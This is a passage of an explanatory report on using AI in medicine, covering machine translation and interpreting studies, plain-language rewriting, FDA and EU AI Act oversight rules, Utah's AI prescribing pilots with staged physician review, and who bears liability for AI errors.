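Professional translation costs about 10 to 30 cents a word, according to Haynes. The typical Seattle instruction was 243 words, so translating it would cost roughly $24 to $73 per language. A hospital that can't afford to have professionals translate everything at that price may still be able to pay them to check AI drafts.

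### Interpreting a live conversation

A translator can correct a leaflet before the patient sees it, but in live interpreting nobody has time to review each sentence before the patient hears it. The software also has more chances to go wrong, because it must turn speech into text, translate the text and speak the result. If it transcribes the name of a drug incorrectly, even an accurate translation of that text will name the wrong drug.

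*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded visits. A researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate, and trained interpreters interpreted the recordings. Professional translators then translated both sets of results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know the source of each judged whether the errors mattered.

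| | Google Translate | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 4 of 28 clinically wrong | 1 of 28 |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 24 of 56 | 3 of 56 |

In one passage, the doctor said to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache". The translation dropped "even" and read "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who was supposed to take a preventive medicine daily could conclude that she should take it only on some days, although no number had changed.

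The study is small, and the results for each language depend heavily on the individual interpreter. All three of the interpreters' serious errors in the less common languages were in Amharic. The study also tested a free general-purpose app. On written transcripts of the Taiwanese consultations, GPT-4o scored a median of 5 out of 5, while Google Translate scored 2. But the researchers left out remarks that all the tools translated identically, which may exaggerate the difference. GPT-4o also didn't have to recognise any speech.

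A purpose-built system did better at conveying meaning. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared their university's English–Spanish app with certified interpreters on three scripted ear, nose and throat visits. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale, and the researchers decided in advance to accept app scores up to 0.3 points below the interpreters'. The app met this standard on medical terms (4.75 against 4.81) and meaning (4.70 against 4.82), but not on clarity (4.36 against 4.88). It was also much less fluent (3.72 against 4.86).

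The raters may have recognised the synthetic voice and rated it lower, and they often disagreed with one another. Still, an anxious patient may miss a correctly translated instruction if the voice is flat, oddly paced and hard to follow. Scripts also leave out the interruptions, accents and half-finished sentences of a real visit.

Clinicians can't easily tell when live translation fails. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations, but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%.

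Interpreting errors can also spread. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the clinical notes of simulated English–Spanish visits. A doctor reviewing such a note would compare it with what the interpreter said, so the note would look right, and the mistake could then pass into the discharge instructions.

Under Section 1557, a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpreting is required, though patients don't have to accept one. According to Haynes, HHS has said that AI can't replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent discussions. Phone interpreters cost about $2 to $5 a minute, or $40 to $100 for a 20-minute visit, which explains much of the interest in AI. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a live translation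 tool in ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Patients may accept a mix of AI and human interpreting. In a study summarised by Mass General Brigham, many patients with limited English were open to AI interpreting but doubted that it would pick up dialect, emotion and cultural context.

### Rewriting medical text in plain language

Plain-language rewriting avoids the main problem with translation, because the doctor can read both versions. But it has its own risks, since the AI has to choose what to leave out. When researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested several language models on simplifying medical reports, the models still oversimplified, invented clinical details and produced incoherent text, according to *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026).

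Suppose the doctor writes: "Discontinue lisinopril. Start losartan 50 mg daily. Check potassium in two weeks." An AI might turn this into: "We have changed your blood pressure pill. Take one a day. Your cough will be gone in a few days." This is easy to read, but it no longer names the drug to stop, so a patient with both bottles at home might take both, which can harm the kidneys. It also leaves out the blood test and adds a promise the doctor never made about the cough. A cough from lisinopril can take weeks to fade.

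The doctor would probably notice the promise, because it is on the page. The missing blood test is harder to spot, as are omissions in an AI's patient history, because there is nothing on the page to notice. A short checklist of drugs stopped, drugs started, doses, tests and warning signs would help. The doctor or a program could look for each item in the new version, which is quicker than comparing the two texts line by line.

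Patients seem to like plain summaries. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026), patients who received a summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions. But a summary can make a conversation easier and still omit something important. Summaries are safer before a consultation than after one, because the surgeon can correct misunderstandings during the visit.

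The Section 1557 rule covers translation for people with limited English, so it doesn't require anyone to check a plain-English rewrite. Many patients need both services, and the order matters. If the AI simplifies the English first, the doctor can approve the simpler version before a translator checks the Spanish. If the AI translates first and then simplifies the Spanish, a doctor who reads only English can't check either step.

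## Who answers for an error, and what the rules require

A US hospital must have a qualified translator check the Spanish instructions for losartan, but no general federal rule similarly requires a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis. Regulators mostly control which products companies may sell and who may practise medicine. Hospitals, professional bodies and the courts largely decide how carefully a doctor should read what an AI produces.

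### Software that a doctor could check

The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains that software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
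2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition requires the software to make review possible, but doesn't require a doctor to review any output. The FDA recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, the information it uses and how they tested it, and that the software point out missing patient data. Software that suggested to a doctor that lisinopril was causing a patient's cough, and showed the relevant line in the medicine list, could be exempt. If it made the same suggestion directly to the patient, it would be a device.

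Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The agency is therefore lenient about a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not about one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

The FDA is also lenient about some tools that give a single recommendation instead of a list. These tools fail the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. For example, software may turn a radiologist's findings into a summary with a proposed diagnosis, which the radiologist then revises. This is close to Rajpurkar and Topol's doctor-first model. If the software also takes measurements from the scan, it is a device that the FDA oversees.

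An exempt tool can reach clinics without FDA review partly because a doctor can check its advice. That check is a weak safeguard if doctors miss as many errors as they did in the inbox experiment, although showing them the basis for each recommendation might help. The exemption also fits the complaint by Toro-Tobon and colleagues that doctors are taking over responsibility for safety from developers.

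The FDA doesn't require a clinician to review the output of every AI device. In 2018 it authorised an AI that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

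Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, rather than requiring review of every output. It requires people to check individual results in only one case, when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Medical AI has no equivalent requirement, so a hospital could probably comply by auditing samples of an AI's work, if that was enough to control the risk.

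These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The National Law Review includes medical devices in that group. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, medical devices have to meet the EU's existing device law.

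### State laws and Utah's staged approach

Some US states come closer to requiring review of every output. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates. The same year, Illinois barred therapists from using an AI-generated treatment plan unless a licensed professional had reviewed and approved it.

Utah starts with full review and lets companies reduce it later. Besides the Doctronic pilot, the state has an agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews certain psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state added pilots for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the state's first to let an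 AI start a treatment.

The table shows how physicians' review changes in two of these pilots. The details come from a fact sheet and the *Frequently Asked Questions*, both by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Stage | Legion: renewals of psychiatric medicines | Nolla: new prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | Two physicians approve every prescription |
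| Result needed to move on | More than 98% agreement with the AI | At least 95% agreement, and no missed safety stops |
| Soon afterwards | Physicians review the next 1,000 requests, with a target above 99% | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Long term | Monthly random samples | Monthly samples of at least 10% |

This resembles the weaker version of the professional bodies' position, in which evidence can justify lighter review of an AI. But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, since a physician who approves everything without reading it always agrees with the AI. If physicians catch only a third of the AI's mistakes, as in the inbox experiment, a 2% disagreement rate could mean that 6% of its decisions are wrong. Utah would get better evidence if physicians decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

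Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's target. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That means they disagreed with a proposed renewal in about 6.5 of every 100 cases. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that most disagreements involved mild risks and that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

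The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to continue the current stage, but it won't justify the later ones. The board has since formed a working group that comments on proposed pilots.

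Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law also restricts prescribing by AI, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

A clinician can be blamed for overriding an AI that was right or for following one that was wrong, like the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule. Negligence generally depends on whether a doctor acted reasonably, so a doctor can be wrong without being liable. But if the AI gave a warning, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor overrode it. Lawton and colleagues expect that clinicians who reject a recommendation will have to justify doing so in court if the patient is harmed. Following the recommendation doesn't protect them either, because the final decision was still theirs.

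Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University's medical school, studies how potential jurors see these cases. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a disease. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's feedback already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient suing the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

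Bernstein concludes that reading twice would take longer but reduce legal liability. Reading twice might also make patients safer, but jurors' opinions can't show whether it does. If it didn't, hospitals would be using radiologists' time mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

In other experiments by Bernstein's group, people judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had found than for missing it without any AI. They were more sympathetic when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Ignoring a warning looks much less careless if most of the AI's warnings are false alarms. Hospitals that measure their AI's error rates could therefore help their doctors in court as well as in the clinic. But mock trials are only a rough guide to real ones, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

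### The clinician as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

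Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine, calling the clinician a "liability sink". In their Shared CAIRE project, NHS clinicians advised actors playing patients on whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. Each clinician held three mock consultations, using three of six arrangements selected at random. One arrangement had no AI. In the others, an AI simulated by the researchers might provide only information, recommend a treatment, or talk to the patient first.

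The clinicians generally preferred an AI that gave them information, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending what to do. They and the patient representatives overwhelmingly believed that the clinician would be liable if something went wrong. Lawton and colleagues think this is correct under current UK law, and they advise hospitals to avoid AI that makes recommendations until the government reforms product liability, the law that lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product.

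An AI that gives only information might not resolve the clinicians' dilemma. If it estimates a high risk and the doctor proceeds anyway, a lawyer can ask about the estimate as easily as about a recommendation. Numbers can also mislead, as they did when radiologists double-counted evidence that the AI had found in the same X-ray. The clinicians preferred this arrangement, but that doesn't show that they made better decisions with it. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has ties to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims.

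The stronger argument is that doctors have little control over an AI model. They can't inspect its training data, retrain it or find out that it fails for patients in another city. Making a doctor pay for such a failure gives the developer less reason to prevent it.

### Why someone near the patient should still answer

Many clinicians would say that a patient needs someone nearby who is responsible for the decision. A developer in another country can't examine her, quickly stop the wrong drug or explain what happened. If doctors faced no consequences for approving bad advice, some would probably check it less carefully. An injured patient may also find it easier to show that a doctor ignored an obvious warning sign than to prove that a language model is defective.

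Lawton and colleagues accept much of this. They want to keep clinicians liable but make developers and hospitals share that liability, an approach they call "clinician responsibility plus". One of their participants, a diabetes specialist, compared AI recommendations to clinical guidelines, which doctors can depart from but remain responsible for applying.

Responding to an error and paying for it can be separate duties. A doctor could explain the mistake to the patient and correct her treatment while the developer or hospital paid compensation. The doctor would still pay for their own carelessness, such as signing a prescription for a drug when the record clearly listed an allergy to it. But a doctor shouldn't have to pay for a fault that no reasonable reviewer would have found.

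### Who would answer after a handover

Suppose a hospital lets an AI take the history of the woman with the cough, and her doctor then wrongly diagnoses bronchitis. Who should answer depends on what went wrong:

| Party | When it would have most to answer for | What could make a claim difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI never asks about medicines, or fails in Spanish although the company sells it for Spanish speakers | The patient must prove a defect, and the developer may say that the doctor should have noticed |
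| Hospital | It used the AI in Spanish after testing it only in English, or left the doctor no time for questions | It may have relied reasonably on the developer's evidence |
| Supervising doctor | The AI's report listed lisinopril and the doctor overlooked it | The doctor may have had no way of knowing what was missing |
| Insurer | It covers the party at fault | The policy may exclude harm caused by AI |

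An insurer can influence how a clinic uses AI. It might charge more to cover a tool without good safety data, or refuse to cover one that acts alone.

Handing whole tasks to AI could make its developers easier to sue. Under the learned intermediary rule in the US, a company that makes a prescription drug or device can often meet its duty to warn of risks by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Developers of clinical AI could try the same defence, but it would be much weaker if no doctor saw the AI's decision before it affected the patient. Patients would still face unsettled US law on when software counts as a product.

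The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software explicitly. The new rules are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawton and colleagues point out that the UK won't benefit, because it has left the EU and still relies on a law from 1987.

Companies can also try to limit their liability by contract. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed Doctronic's terms of service and found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals.

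Utah now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. These companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims. Patients can still sue. The acne agreement also preserves most other legal remedies, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

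Every prescription in the pilots also carries the name of a licensed physician. Once review happens only afterwards, the patient may take the first pill before that physician has seen the prescription. Utah says a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. It is reasonable to hold the physician responsible for a bad protocol, such as one that leaves out questions about side effects. But if the software doesn't follow a sound protocol, blaming the physician would make them a moral crumple zone without even a chance to catch the mistake.

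### The example of nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Medicine already lets some clinicians other than doctors treat patients without a doctor checking each decision. Many US states allow nurse practitioners to work independently, while others require an agreement with a physician. Physician assistants usually work with a physician. Such an agreement may set out which patients the clinician can treat and when they must ask for help, and the physician may review only a sample of their records.

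Utah's pilots follow a similar pattern. They cover a limited list of conditions or medicines, have rules for referring patients to a doctor, and eventually move from reviewing every case to reviewing samples. The state's slides list "AI under physician collaboration and oversight" as one possible long-term model. Another is a kind of medical licence that an AI would earn through training and a "digital residency".

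The comparison shows that a doctor can supervise care without redoing it. It also suggests that a supervising doctor should answer for giving unclear instructions, ignoring warning signs, or letting someone do work beyond their ability. The doctor's liability varies between states and workplaces, but it doesn't normally replace the responsibility of the person who treated the patient.

An AI can't take responsibility for an error as a nurse practitioner can, so the supervising doctor may bear the nurse practitioner's share of the blame as well as their own. For supervising an AI to be comparable to supervising a nurse practitioner, the developer or the clinic would have to take that share.

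Supervising an AI also differs from supervising a nurse practitioner. Nurse practitioners can examine patients and notice when a case seems odd, and their training and exams give the supervisor some idea of what they know. An AI may be excellent at rare diseases and still fail to use an answer the patient has just given it. A software update can also suddenly change its abilities, so the supervisor may have to assess it again.

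An AI can also repeat a mistake far more quickly than a clinician can. Suppose it writes one dangerous prescription in every 500, and doctors review a random 10% of its work. After 1,000 prescriptions, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including a dangerous one. After 10,000, the chance is about 86%, but by then roughly 20 patients have received a dangerous prescription. A nurse practitioner might take years to write 10,000 prescriptions, while a popular AI service could do it in days. But the developer can correct the AI for every patient at once, which no one can do for a whole profession.

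In addition to sample reviews, Utah requires companies in its acne and pelvic floor pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every case. This works well for harm that patients notice and report, but less well for a cough that neither the patient nor the AI connects with a pill.

For prescription renewals, a pharmacist may be a closer comparison. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of some medicines without a new authorisation from the prescriber. But usually the pharmacist can talk to the patient and may know them, and the refill is only a stopgap. The state's AI office accepts in its May memorandum that this precedent doesn't fully justify Doctronic's model, because long-term treatment depends on changes in the patient's health that an online chat may miss.

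Another option is to keep a licensed person with the patient but use less of a specialist's time. Utah is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make some diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The hygienist can look in the patient's mouth, stop if something seems wrong and answer for their own part in the decision. But a hygienist who can't tell when the AI has misread an X-ray is approving work they can't check, much like a doctor who signs a translation they can't read.
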